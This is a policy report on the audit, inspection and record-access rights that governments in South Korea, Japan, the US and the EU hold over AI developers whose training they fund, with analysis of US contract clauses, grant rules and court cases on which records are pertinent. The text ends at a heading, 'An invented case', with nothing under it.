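# Audit and inspection rights over AI developers after publicly funded training

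## What states fund and what an audit right is

Training an AI model means running large amounts of data through specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), until the model's internal numbers, called weights, produce useful answers. The chips are expensive to buy or rent, and in the last few years South Korea, Japan and the United States have set up programs that pay part of the cost for companies or researchers. An audit right is a condition that can come with this support. It entitles a named body to check, during or after the work, what the recipient trained, how it used the support, what has happened to the model since, and whether the recipient followed the safety practices it promised. In this report, an award is any grant, contract, agreement or allocation of computing time by which a state supports a training run.

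### Forms of support and who receives them

A cash grant pays some of the developer's costs, such as wages, data or chip rental, and invoices record the spending. Under a purchase contract, the state buys a model or a service. It mainly needs to verify that it got what it ordered and, if the price depends on the supplier's costs, that those costs were real.

Computing time is the form of support most specific to AI. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. A ministry may own the machine, rent one from a cloud company and pass the hours on, or refund part of the developer's own rental bill. When the ministry provides the hours for free, no money reaches the developer, so the evidence of how it used them is in the machine's usage logs rather than the developer's accounts.

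South Korea combines several of these forms in its project to build a domestic foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament with a total budget of about $350 million, in which the government supplies chips, training data and money for hiring, and eliminates the weakest teams roughly every six months. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are the three remaining teams, and that the science ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027.

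Japan's GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) program subsidizes developers' computing costs. The economy ministry, METI, opened the fourth round of support since February 2024 with its notice *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). According to OECD's *GENIAC* (2026), recipients include start-ups, established companies and academic groups, and the funding covers only part of their costs.

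In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. In September 2026, NSF reported that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, with over 25 private partners. The work is scientific and fairly small in scale. For example, one team described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* used the program's computing to train a model that identifies crop pests.

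The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is much larger. This national effort to apply AI to science, led by the White House, began at the Department of Energy and has since spread across the government. More than 15 federal agencies are to contribute research awards, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Companies also contribute. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced over $800 million in support from partners, including computing credits and access to models. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI.

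### How far US frontier developers depend on public computing

The largest US developers train on machines owned by private cloud companies or their own parent companies, and do not depend on public computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing supply, estimates the capacity of five of these developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), using the Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, as the unit. The group's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the owners of the machines.

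| Developer | Capacity at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents (median estimate) | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Amazon, Google; in 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

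The estimates are rough (the range for Google DeepMind is about 1 million to 2.5 million), but they are precise enough to show the difference in scale. In the first round of the Korean tournament, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s for three teams in total. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was more than 500 times that. Epoch AI names no public body among the suppliers. One of these companies might have a small research allocation that such a count would miss, but it would hardly be enough to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of the time.

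*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities owned about 60% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Ownership understates what public bodies can use, since they can rent from private clouds, but it shows who has the machines and the logs. In the Korean case, the government rented its first-round chips from SK Telecom and Naver, both contestants at the time. An auditor who wanted a rival team's usage logs would have had to get them from one of those two companies, so an audit right that bound only the team receiving the compute hours would not have been enough.

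Audit rights attached to public training support therefore do not currently apply to the training runs behind the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They can apply to the Korean and Japanese developers, the academic users of the NSF program, and the teams with Genesis Mission awards. According to Wilkinson, more companies joined the first 278 funded Genesis projects than any other kind of organization, so a US frontier developer could become subject to an audit clause by joining one. The clause would cover the company's main models only if they were part of the funded project. A company that donates computing credits has received nothing it must account for.

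This could change if states begin to pay for frontier models directly. South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into a separate frontier project from 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs, and private investors would have to match it. The government intends to take equity, which would make it a part-owner.

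### Audit, inspection, evaluation and monitoring

The terms "post-award audit", "inspection", "model evaluation" and "continuous monitoring" are often used interchangeably, although they call for different kinds of access. A post-award audit examines whether the recipient kept the terms of the award, either while it is running or after it ends. The auditor collects evidence, compares it with a fixed criterion, such as a clause in the agreement or a rule on allowable costs, and reports how well the two match. Inspection means examining a site, system or model directly rather than reading records about it. An audit may include inspections, but many audits involve only paperwork. In a model evaluation, testers run the model on a set of tasks and score its answers. In continuous monitoring, someone watches an ongoing flow of data, such as hourly figures on chip use, while the work goes on.

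In the current round of the Korean tournament, for example, the ministry values the support at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team, the price of renting some 1,000 GPUs for six months, according to 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (in Korean). If the GPUs ran day and night, they would provide about 4.4 million GPU-hours.

An auditor would ask for the rental invoices, the logs of every job on the machines and the list of datasets, and would compare them with the agreement. If the logs show 3 million hours spent on the promised model and 1.4 million on another of the company's products, the audit has found a possible breach, however good the promised model is. An inspector would visit the data center to check that the chips exist and see who is using them, or would open a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) to confirm that it has the declared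 design. With monitoring, the ministry would have seen the 1.4 million hours being used week by week and could have asked about them immediately.

In August 2026, at the end of the previous round, the ministry carried out an evaluation that gave up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert judgment and 25 for user judgment. Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the firm behind one of the tests, which said it had found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting. Evaluation scores can strengthen or weaken such a suspicion, but settling it requires an audit of what went into the training data.

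### What an auditor may want to see

The first thing an audit right can cover is the record of the training: job logs, GPU-hours, datasets, code versions, checkpoints and spending. These records are the most closely tied to the award because the state paid for the activity they describe, so they are the ones a developer will find it hardest to argue the state has no right to see.

Deployments are the places where the developer itself uses the model, such as a chatbot, a paid service for other companies, or a tool for its own staff. An auditor might want to know which version each deployment runs, and whether a model trained for hospitals, for example, is now also used to sell advertising.

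Downstream uses are what customers, partners and strangers do with the model, including copies they have altered. The developer may have few records of these uses to show an auditor. A company that serves a model from its own computers can keep records of its customers' use, but one that has published the weights usually cannot know who is running them. The Korean project requires its teams to publish their technical components openly, which spreads the benefit of public money but also limits what an auditor could later trace.

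Safety practices are the last item and the least like ordinary accounting. They include how a developer tests models before release, protects the weights from theft, and handles incidents, as well as who in the company can stop a launch. Documents cover only part of this, so an auditor also has to interview staff and try out the safeguards, which takes technical skill as well as a legal right of entry.

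### Who may hold the right

An access right, the legal entitlement to see records, sites, systems or staff, belongs to a particular body. The most obvious holder is the funding agency, whose staff know the project well but also chose the recipient and would like the program to look successful. An inspector general, the independent watchdog inside a US federal agency, can examine both the recipient and the agency's handling of the award. National audit offices stand outside the ministries. The US one, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), works for Congress, and South Korea and Japan each have an audit board. Some agencies specialize in one kind of spending, such as the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits the costs that US defense contractors charge to the government. A state can also appoint a private auditor, such as an accounting firm or a company that tests AI models.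 This brings in skills the agency may lack, but it lets one more company see the developer's secrets.

If an award gives access only to the ministry and its accountants, a government body with expert model testers has no right of access under that award. In the United States, this could affect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. CAISI would then need its own access term or an invitation from a body that has one.

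### After the computing time is used

During a training run, the state can put pressure on the developer simply by withholding chips. The Korean tournament does this regularly by requiring each team to pass an evaluation before it receives computing for the next round. Once a recipient has used up its computing hours, the state can no longer halt the run or withhold chips, but the model remains useful. Its developer can copy the weights at almost no cost, sell access to them, license them to a partner or train them further into a new product.

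Motif Technologies, a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people, shows how fast a state can lose most of its leverage over a developer it has funded. Kan and colleagues report that all four teams then in the tournament published their newest models in July 2026. On August 18 the ministry announced that Motif was out. The ministry then had no further allotment to withhold from the company, and anyone who wanted the model could already have downloaded it. But 안 reports that the vice minister said at the ministry's briefing that Motif could still apply to other government programs, and a company that hopes for another award has a reason to answer questions about the last one. That reason is weaker for a developer that has found private investors or moved abroad.

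Evidence is also lost over time as rented machines go to other customers, logs get overwritten and engineers change jobs. Developers have a reason to delete old checkpoints, because a long run can produce many copies of a model, and a single copy with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Three of GENIAC's four rounds have already ended, the first in August 2024. An auditor who examined one of those early projects now would depend almost entirely on what the developer or the company that rented out the chips had chosen or promised to keep.

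An equity stake like the one South Korea plans in its frontier project would reduce the problem, because a shareholder keeps some influence after training ends. The ministry has not yet decided how to structure that investment. A state that provides only ordinary grants and computing time has no such stake, so what it can demand two years later depends on the terms it set before training began and on any general audit law that applies.

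## Access rights that come with each kind of award

An agency that funds a training run usually starts from the standard audit terms that come with the legal instrument it picks, such as a contract or a grant. These terms set who may see the recipient's records, and they differ widely between instruments. Under a US contract that repays a developer's costs, the agency can inspect invoices, job logs and the developer's own data center, whereas a commercial purchase of the same model gives it almost no access. None of the standard terms compared here expressly grants a right to test an AI model, so an agency that wants one has to add it.

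### The standard US contract clause

When a US agency negotiates a contract instead of taking sealed bids, it usually includes clause 52.215-2, *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Several of the clause's seven paragraphs apply only to some types of contract.

Paragraph (a) defines records as books, documents, accounting procedures and practices, and other data of any type, on paper or in a computer. A log of GPU jobs is therefore a record, just as an invoice is. It is less clear whether the model's weights are records. They are computer data, but they are also the product of the work, and the definition's examples come from bookkeeping. The definition does not itself grant access to records, because each of the access rights that follow has its own purpose.

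Paragraph (b) contains the strongest right, which concerns costs. It applies when the price depends on what the contractor spends or how long its staff work, as in cost-reimbursement, incentive, time-and-materials and labor-hour contracts. The contractor must keep records that properly show all the costs it claims, and the agency may examine and audit those records. If a developer charges $8 million for rented chips, for example, the auditor can ask for the rental invoices and the job logs that support them.

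The same paragraph lets the agency inspect the contractor's plants "at all reasonable times" if they are engaged in the work. If a developer has its own data center, the agency can visit the machines. If the developer rents its chips, the building belongs to a cloud company, and the agency needs a flow-down clause, a term that the recipient must repeat in its subcontracts. Paragraph (g) requires the clause only in subcontracts above a threshold for small purchases, and only if the subcontract is cost-based, requires certified pricing data or calls for the reports described below. A subcontract to rent chips at a listed price would usually meet none of these conditions.

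Paragraph (c) covers pricing data. For some contracts, the agency requires the contractor to certify that the figures behind its price are accurate, complete and current. To check those figures, and only for that purpose, the agency may examine all records related to the contract's proposal, negotiation, pricing and performance, including computations and projections. In a training contract, these would include the spreadsheet in which the developer estimated how many GPU-hours the run would need. This right applies even when the price is fixed.

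Paragraph (d) gives GAO its own right of access, however the contract is priced. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may examine "directly pertinent records involving transactions related to this contract", a phrase the courts have had to interpret. GAO may also interview any current employee about those transactions. The Defense Department and two civilian agencies added the interview right on Congress's instructions, in an interim rule published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2008-026, GAO Access to Contractor Employees* (2009). The interview right does not cover former employees, which matters in an industry where engineers change jobs often.

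GAO's right is also limited because paragraph (d) does not require a contractor to create or keep records that it would not keep in the ordinary course of business or under another law. A developer that routinely deletes its job logs after a month would not breach this paragraph. It might still breach the cost paragraph if the contract is cost-based and the logs were needed to support its claims.

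Paragraph (e) may be the most useful one for an agency that funds AI training. If the contract requires cost, funding or performance reports, the agency may examine the supporting records to check both the reported data and the procedures that produced it. An agency that required a monthly report of GPU-hours by project, for example, would have the right to see the logs. It could also define performance reports to include safety test results. The standard clause comes no closer than this to covering safety practices, and it does so only if the agency has written the reporting duty into the contract.

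Under paragraph (f), the contractor must make all these records available at its office until three years after final payment. If the agency terminates the contract, the three years run from the settlement. Records that relate to a dispute must remain available until the dispute is resolved. Another law or contract term can lengthen the period, and the FAR's retention rules shorten it for some records. The defense statute behind the clause, section 3841 of Title 10 of the United States Code, also ends the agency's and GAO's authority three years after final payment. At that point, a developer may well still be selling the model or products built from it.

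The FAR also contains a stronger version, called Alternate I. Agencies used it for contracts under the Recovery Act, the 2009 US stimulus law. That law gave GAO and the inspectors general wider powers over the money, according to a Federal Register notice from the same year. Alternate I drops the word "directly", so a record need only pertain to the contract and involve transactions relating to it. It also extends access to inspectors general, allows interviews with "any officer or employee", and must be included in all subcontracts, regardless of size or pricing type. However, an inspector general's right to conduct interviews covers only the main contractor's staff. Congress could attach similar terms to funding for AI training without creating a new kind of right.

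### Fixed prices and commercial purchases

If an agency pays a developer a fixed $10 million for a model, regardless of what training costs, the cost paragraph and its right to inspect the plant do not apply. GAO's right and the right to check reports still apply, as does the pricing-data right if the agency required certified data. This difference makes sense because a developer that wastes chips under a fixed price loses its own money. But the government may have other reasons to look at the logs. For example, it may have paid for a model trained on approved data, and it cannot confirm that from the accounts alone.

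Audit rights are narrower still in commercial purchases. When these purchases are exempt from certified pricing data requirements, agencies normally use clause 52.212-5 instead of 52.215-2. According to the same 2009 notice, 52.212-5 lets GAO audit the main contractor but not its subcontractors. The contracting agency gets no general right to audit costs.

This suits the purchase of an existing chatbot, where the agency has little more claim than other customers to see the training records. It suits a new training run less well. Even so, the definition of commercial software proposed in June 2026 includes software not yet offered to the public if the seller will offer it in time for delivery, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026). Under that definition, a developer could argue that its half-trained model qualifies because it plans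 to sell access by the delivery date. An agency that wants to see how the developer trained the model would have to resist that argument or negotiate its own access term.

### The rewrite of the purchasing rules

The FAR is undergoing its largest revision since its creation more than four decades ago. A 2025 executive order directed that it keep only provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". Agencies first adopted model text as a temporary departure from the official rules. In June 2026 the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three releases of formal proposals. A second group, on September 18, covered the parts on commercial purchases and negotiated contracts, with comments due a month later. By then eight of the twelve planned rulemakings had begun and none of the September proposals had a date for a final rule, according to *FAR Council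 Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein.

The audit clause has so far stayed in the official text. A February 2026 Federal Register notice still described its record-keeping duty, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation edition effective March 13, 2026 contains the clause's June 2020 wording. On March 16, defense contracting officers switched to the revised rules on negotiated contracts. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) keeps at least one separate audit right, which requires contractors that propose standard labor and overhead rates for future contracts to let the government examine the records behind them.

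Statute limits how much the rewrite can remove. Section 3841 authorizes defense agencies to inspect plants and to audit cost and pricing records. It also requires a GAO access term in nearly every negotiated contract above the small-purchase threshold, though agencies can exempt some foreign contractors. Congress gave civilian agencies matching audit authority in the 1990s (Federal Register, 1995). The rewrite could more easily remove the paragraph on reports, because section 3841 contains no equivalent. An agency that plans to use that paragraph to check GPU-hours or safety tests would be safer copying its wording into the contract than relying on the standard clause to keep it.

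One of the June proposals would reduce auditing directly. When an agency terminates a contract now, it must have the contractor's settlement claim audited if the claim is above certain amounts. Redstone GCI notes that under the proposal, the contracting officer would decide whether an audit is necessary based on the risk. If an agency cancelled a training run halfway, it could then pay the developer's claim for chips and staff without an audit.

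### Grants

The basic rule for US grants is section 200.337 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Access to records* (2024). It lets the funding agency, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and any "pass-through entity" see any records "pertinent to the Federal award" for audits, site visits or any other official use. A university that receives federal money and gives part of it to a partner is one example of a pass-through entity.

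Officials may interview the recipient's staff about the records or the award in general, whereas GAO's interviews under a contract must concern transactions. An inspector general could therefore ask an engineer how the team chose its training data without first connecting the question to a payment. The time limit is also looser than under a contract, because access lasts as long as the recipient keeps the records, even after the required retention period. This gives a recipient that dislikes scrutiny a reason to delete files as soon as the rules permit.

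The same section forbids agencies to "impose any other access requirements" on recipients. This could prevent a grant officer from adding a term that lets CAISI, the government's model-testing body, examine the weights on request. The officer could argue that the prohibition concerns only duration, since it appears in a paragraph about how long access lasts. It would be less risky to require the recipient to deliver a copy of the model or a set of test results under the grant, because a delivery requirement is easier to distinguish from an access requirement.

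These rules are written mainly for universities, other nonprofits, and state and local governments. Section 200.101 lets agencies decide whether to apply most of them to for-profit recipients. A university that trains a model with a federal grant is covered, but whether a start-up is covered depends on the agency's regulations and the terms of the award.

### Energy Department agreements

The Energy Department, where the Genesis Mission began, can also use an "other transaction", an agreement that is neither a standard contract nor a grant and whose terms are mostly negotiable. The rules for these agreements are in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), part 930 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 930.340 gives the department "an unfettered right of timely access" to any of the awardee's records pertinent to the award. Officials may copy and audit the records and interview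 staff about them. Inspectors general and GAO keep whatever access other laws give them.

The word "unfettered" overstates the right, since a company can still dispute whether a record is pertinent. Until January 2025, the department had separate access rules for companies and nonprofits. When the Department of Energy (2025) rewrote them, it removed the section on companies, turned the one on nonprofits into section 930.340, and described the revised sections as leaving existing requirements substantially unchanged. A company might therefore also argue that the department never meant to widen access to company records. The current text makes this hard to sustain, because it covers any "awardee" and has no exception for companies.

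A right to open files does not mean that an audit will take place. Under section 930.215, if an agreement that reimburses spending provides for audits of a company, the department's officer must also specify:

- whether DCAA or an independent public accountant will do the work
- what the audits will cover, and under which standards
- who pays
- what remedies apply if the company has broken the terms
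- who receives the reports
- how long the auditor keeps its working papers, and who may see them

If the agreement has no audit term, nobody has to audit the company. If it has one, the term's item on coverage is an obvious place for the department to list GPU logs, datasets or the developer's safety procedures.

The part's cost-sharing rules let the department audit spending on the whole project, including private money. The awardee normally pays at least half of the project's costs, and its contribution must be verifiable from its records. If a developer counts time on its own chips toward its share, it needs records that prove the use and value of that time.

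Awardees must keep records for three years after their final financial or performance report, or longer if an audit or dispute is still open. If a company breaks the terms, the department can withhold payments, refuse to cover costs, end the agreement or deny it further awards for the project. Confidential business plans and technical information that companies submit with a proposal are exempt from public disclosure requests for five years, and in some cases commercial information from the project can stay protected for up to thirty. These protections make it less risky for a developer to show the government a training method. However, the department's senior procurement official can approve departures from most of these rules, so a developer that the department badly wants could negotiate weaker access.

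### Genesis Mission projects and national laboratory computers

A July 2026 clause in the contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, sets terms for partners that join a laboratory's project under the Genesis Mission funding call. Fermilab's *Contractor's Obligations Regarding Funding Opportunity Announcement DE-FOA-0003612 Genesis Mission* (2026) defines an "AI Artifact" as almost everything a training project produces, including datasets, code, weights, prompts, outputs and test suites. The partners must agree in advance who holds the rights to these artifacts. If the project is not open research, each party must also show on request where its data came from or what license covers it.

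These terms protect the government mainly by giving it ownership-like rights over what a partner delivers. If a milestone requires the partner to deliver the model's weights, the government receives a permanent license to use and modify them, so it could test the model without asking to see the partner's systems. The partner can restrict disclosure outside the government for up to five years, or longer with permission. The license does not cover material the partner is not required to deliver, such as earlier checkpoints or internal safety discussions. The clause gives the government no general right to audit the partner's records, although the laboratory's main contract or other award terms may.

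Its security terms are more intrusive. The department reviews foreign influence throughout the project, and partners must answer its requests for information and report most relevant changes within 15 business days. The department can remove a person from the project, restrict access to data or withhold payment, and the partner cannot appeal a review's outcome. For two years after a project that is not open research, the partner needs permission before it gives foreign-controlled entities access to the project's non-public data, unless it releases the material to everyone. These terms do control use after training, but they are meant to protect national security and economic advantage, so a model that gives dangerous advice to American users would not trigger them.

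Companies can also apply directly for time on the Energy Department's supercomputers. They generally pay nothing if they will publish their results and the full cost if they want to keep them private. The department's usual login notice states that authorized staff may monitor, copy, audit and inspect users' activity and any file on the system. The laboratory does not have to ask the user for a job log, because its own machine produced it. This access is probably the simplest way for a state to verify what it paid for, but it ends when the user copies the weights elsewhere and the laboratory clears the files.

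### Defense prototypes

The Defense Department uses other transactions for prototypes under section 4022 of title 10, the successor to an authority from the 1990s. A model that helps analysts read satellite images could be such a prototype. An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in total payments must give GAO access to records. The Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2001) added this requirement to the department's rules, along with limits that Congress had added.

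The GAO access requirement does not apply to a party that has had no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year. An AI start-up without earlier federal work could thus receive $50 million without giving GAO audit access. If a company's only such agreements are cooperative agreements or other transactions, GAO gets no more access than those agreements already allow. A senior contracting official can also waive the clause in the public interest after notifying Congress. Any access GAO has ends three years after final payment.

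The exceptions exist because the department wanted to attract companies that would refuse ordinary government accounting, and they may well have attracted some. But they exempt the companies the government has the least experience with. The statute also gives the department itself no standard right equivalent to the FAR's cost audit, so the program office has to negotiate any access it wants.

### European grants and computing time

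Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research program, uses a model grant agreement that binds both companies and universities. Article 25 allows the funding body to carry out checks, project reviews and audits. It can check costs, reports and results at any time. In a review, it examines whether the project is doing what it promised, often with outside experts, and the recipient may object to an expert on grounds of commercial confidentiality. In an audit, it may examine complete accounts and visit the recipient's premises. The funding body can normally start a review or an audit up to two years after final payment, while recipients must usually keep records for five years.

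The EU's anti-fraud office, public prosecutor and Court of Auditors have separate powers of investigation and audit. The project reviews are the most relevant to AI, because they cover compliance with the whole agreement as well as spending. If the project plan includes a promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, reviewers can ask for the evidence. US contract auditors could get the same material only if the developer had a specific duty to report it.

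EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, awards computing time instead of money. Users must submit a final report on their project, and the center that runs the machine has the usage logs. Like the American laboratories' logs, these cover only what happened on the machine.

### Choosing between the instruments

A cost-based contract gives the agency the best view of spending on a training run whose cost nobody can predict, but it requires the developer to keep accounts that separate the government's work from its other work. Many AI companies have never kept such accounts and may prefer to do without the money. A fixed-price contract avoids this requirement and leaves the agency the right to check required reports. Commercial terms are the fastest option and are reasonable when the agency wants a finished product and has no interest in how the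 company made it.

Grants allow the broadest discussions with staff and set no end date for access, which suits research with uncertain results. However, the ban on extra access requirements makes them poorly suited to unusual inspection terms. An other transaction can include model testing, longer access or visits to a rented data center, but only if the agency has the skill and bargaining power to obtain them. A developer that already has more chips than the state can offer will not agree to much. If the state can supply the machine, it gets usage records without needing the developer's cooperation.

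| Instrument | Who has access | To what | For how long | Model behavior or safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cost-based contract | Agency, GAO | Cost records, the contractor's plants, records behind reports; GAO can interview current staff | 3 years after final payment | Only through required reports |
| US fixed-price negotiated contract | Agency, GAO | Records behind reports and certified prices; GAO can interview current staff | 3 years after final payment | Only through required reports |
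| US commercial purchase | GAO | Pertinent records of the main contractor | 3 years after final payment | No |
| US grant, where the rules apply | Agency, pass-through entity, inspector general, GAO | Pertinent records, site visits, staff interviews | As long as the records exist | Related records and interviews, but no right to test |
| Energy Department other transaction | Department; others under separate laws | Pertinent records and interviews; audits if agreed | Recipient keeps records 3 years after its final report | If negotiated |
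| Defense prototype agreement above $5 million | GAO, with exceptions; department if negotiated | Records | 3 years after final payment for GAO | If negotiated |
| Fermilab's Genesis partner terms | Energy Department | Delivered data and models, security disclosures | License to delivered material is permanent | Delivered models can be tested |
| Time on an Energy Department supercomputer | Authorized laboratory and government staff | Activity and files on the machine | While logs and files remain | Only what is on the machine |
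| Horizon Europe grant | Funding body and EU audit and fraud bodies | Accounts, premises, project results | Reviews and audits can start up to 2 years after final payment | If the project plan includes it |
| EuroHPC computing time | Computing center, EuroHPC | Usage logs, final report | While the center keeps them | No standard right |

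## Deciding which records belong to the award

Most access rights under US awards cover only pertinent records, meaning records related closely enough to the award. This limit is hard to apply in an AI company because the same chips, datasets and engineers often serve several models. A log of the company's use of the state's computing time may also list jobs for an unrelated product, and one safety review may cover every model the company sells. US courts set the main rules for which records are pertinent in the 1980s, in disputes over drug prices and shipyard accounts.

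### Research and overhead under a fixed price

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (1983). Merck had sold medicines to two federal agencies under four fixed-price contracts, at prices based on its catalog or set by competition. In 1974 GAO demanded Merck's cost records to check whether the prices were reasonable. Merck refused and sued.

The contracts gave GAO access to "directly pertinent" records. The Court traced the phrase to a 1951 compromise in Congress. Representative Hardy had proposed access to any pertinent record, so that GAO could detect fraud and waste. Representative Hoffman feared "unnecessary snooping expeditions" and got the House to add "directly". The Court therefore weighed the public's interest in checking prices against the company's interest in privacy.

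Bowsher v. Merck let GAO see records of Merck's direct costs, which are costs a company can trace to a particular product. These included materials, labor, royalties, delivery and factory overhead. GAO could not see records of research, marketing, distribution or general administration. These indirect costs support many products, so any share assigned to one drug is partly arbitrary, and examining them would reveal much of Merck's private business.

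The government argued that its payments went into the same pool of money that paid for Merck's research, so the research records were pertinent too. The Court replied that this reasoning would open nearly all of a company's records to inspection, including those for products the government never bought. The government also noted that direct costs might be as little as 9% of a drug's sale price, so GAO would learn little from records of those costs about whether the price was fair. The Court thought Congress had accepted that drawback when it added the limit, and that only Congress could remove the limit.

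Justice White, dissenting in part in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co*, read the law as giving GAO reasonable access to the records it needed to detect excessive prices. He would have let GAO examine the records of any indirect cost that it could prove had a direct and substantial effect on the price. The majority expected this test to cause long lawsuits and preferred a fixed rule.

The AI equivalent would be a fixed-price contract for a new model. The developer can trace the main training run to that model, so GAO could probably see the run's cost records. Small experiments, abandoned runs and data collection that benefit all the company's models look more like Merck's research, so GAO probably could not see records of them, even if the experiments used more chips than the main run.

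The ruling has two exceptions. If a contract reimburses costs, GAO may examine the indirect costs that the contractor bills, because the contractor has claimed that they belong to the contract by billing them. GAO may also examine records of indirect costs that a company has already assigned to the product for its own purposes. A developer that divides its research computing costs among its models would therefore open more records to GAO than one that keeps a single total.

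The rules for US grants and for the Energy Department's other transactions use only the word "pertinent", as Hardy's bill did before the House amended it. The Court's reasoning implies that this word alone covers a broader set of records, but the justices did not have to decide how broad.

### Opinions and facts under cost-based contracts

When the government repays a contractor's costs, its auditors can see overhead records, but not every record. *United States of America v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company*, a January 1988 ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned a shipyard that did about 98% of its work for the US government. DCAA, the defense audit agency, had subpoenaed the reports and working papers of the yard's nine internal auditors, who reviewed how well each department worked and recommended improvements to management.

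The court refused to enforce the subpoena for the internal audits. Congress had passed the access law in 1948 after a subcontractor allegedly charged an Air Force general's Cadillac and apartment redecoration as business expenses, and the judges concluded that the law was meant to let auditors verify claimed costs. The internal audits contained opinions about departments, not facts about the costs of a particular contract, and DCAA could already see the invoices and timesheets behind them. The judges added that internal auditors may be franker if their reports stay confidential.

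DCAA also argued that the yard's 98% government share was enough to justify access. The judges saw some common sense in this argument but found no basis for it in the statute and no workable way to apply it to a company with a smaller share. They noted that the Defense Department's inspector general has much wider power to subpoena evidence when investigating fraud, waste and abuse.

In December 1988, the Fourth Circuit decided a second case of the same name, this time about tax returns, financial statements and their supporting schedules. The yard argued that DCAA could see only the data the company had used to calculate its charges. The court held that DCAA may demand objective facts that help it verify costs, whether or not the company used them in its billing. For example, if a contractor charges the government for a warehouse and sublets part of it, the rental income should reduce the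 charge, and the financial statements would show that income. The court sent the case back for the lower court to review each request individually.

If a developer bills the government for a whole GPU cluster but trains its own product on a third of it, the logs of the private jobs are evidence of an overcharge. The Defense Contract Audit Agency could probably demand those logs, even though the jobs have nothing to do with the contract. However, an access right based on costs would usually not cover safety records. A memo in which safety staff argue against releasing a model resembles an internal audit, and raw safety test scores, though factual, seldom help anyone verify a cost.

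Congress rewrote the access statute in 1994, and the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines records as broadly as the standard contract clause does. A court might now be less willing to exclude a document for containing opinions. But the definition doesn't specify how closely a record must relate to a contract, and DCAA still had trouble getting internal audits long after 1994.

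### The 2013 law on internal audit reports

In 2011, GAO's *Defense Contract Audits* examined how seven defense companies shared their internal audits with DCAA. A Senate report reprinted in Wifcon's *Department of Defense Access to, Use of, and Safeguards and Protections* summarizes the findings. Access was uneven, and one company gave none. DCAA also asked for few reports, partly because its auditors could not tell which were relevant.

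The Senate then proposed to clarify DCAA's access and to let the government count a refusal against a company when rating its business systems, such as its accounting system. The final law, section 832 of the defense authorization act for 2013, dropped this penalty. It required DCAA to document why it needed a report, what it had requested and how the company had responded. It also let DCAA use the reports only to test a company's internal controls and the reliability of its business systems. Nothing in the section requires a company to hand over a report, and National Law Review's *Smash Grab Redux* complained that Congress seemed to have given DCAA permission but forgotten to give it authority.

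DCAA was slow to follow even the documentation rules. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2014) examined eight randomly selected requests and found that none had complete records of all three items. The sample was too small to estimate a rate for the whole agency. DCAA tightened its guidance in May 2015, but it still called the lack of access a significant challenge in its report to Congress that year, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DCAA's 4th Annual Report to Congress Will Look Familiar to Many* (2015).

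DCAA's manual, *CAM Chapter 04* (2025), now requires a central contact for each major contractor. This person obtains a list of the company's internal audits twice a year and explains in each request for a report how it would help. Some companies provide copies, while others only let auditors read the report and take notes.

An agency that funds AI training could copy the list and the restriction on use. Auditors need the list because they cannot ask for a safety review they don't know exists. The restriction may lead staff to write more frankly, because the state could use their reviews only to judge whether the company's controls work. But the agency would also have to add a duty to produce the reviews, which section 832 lacks.

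### An invented case

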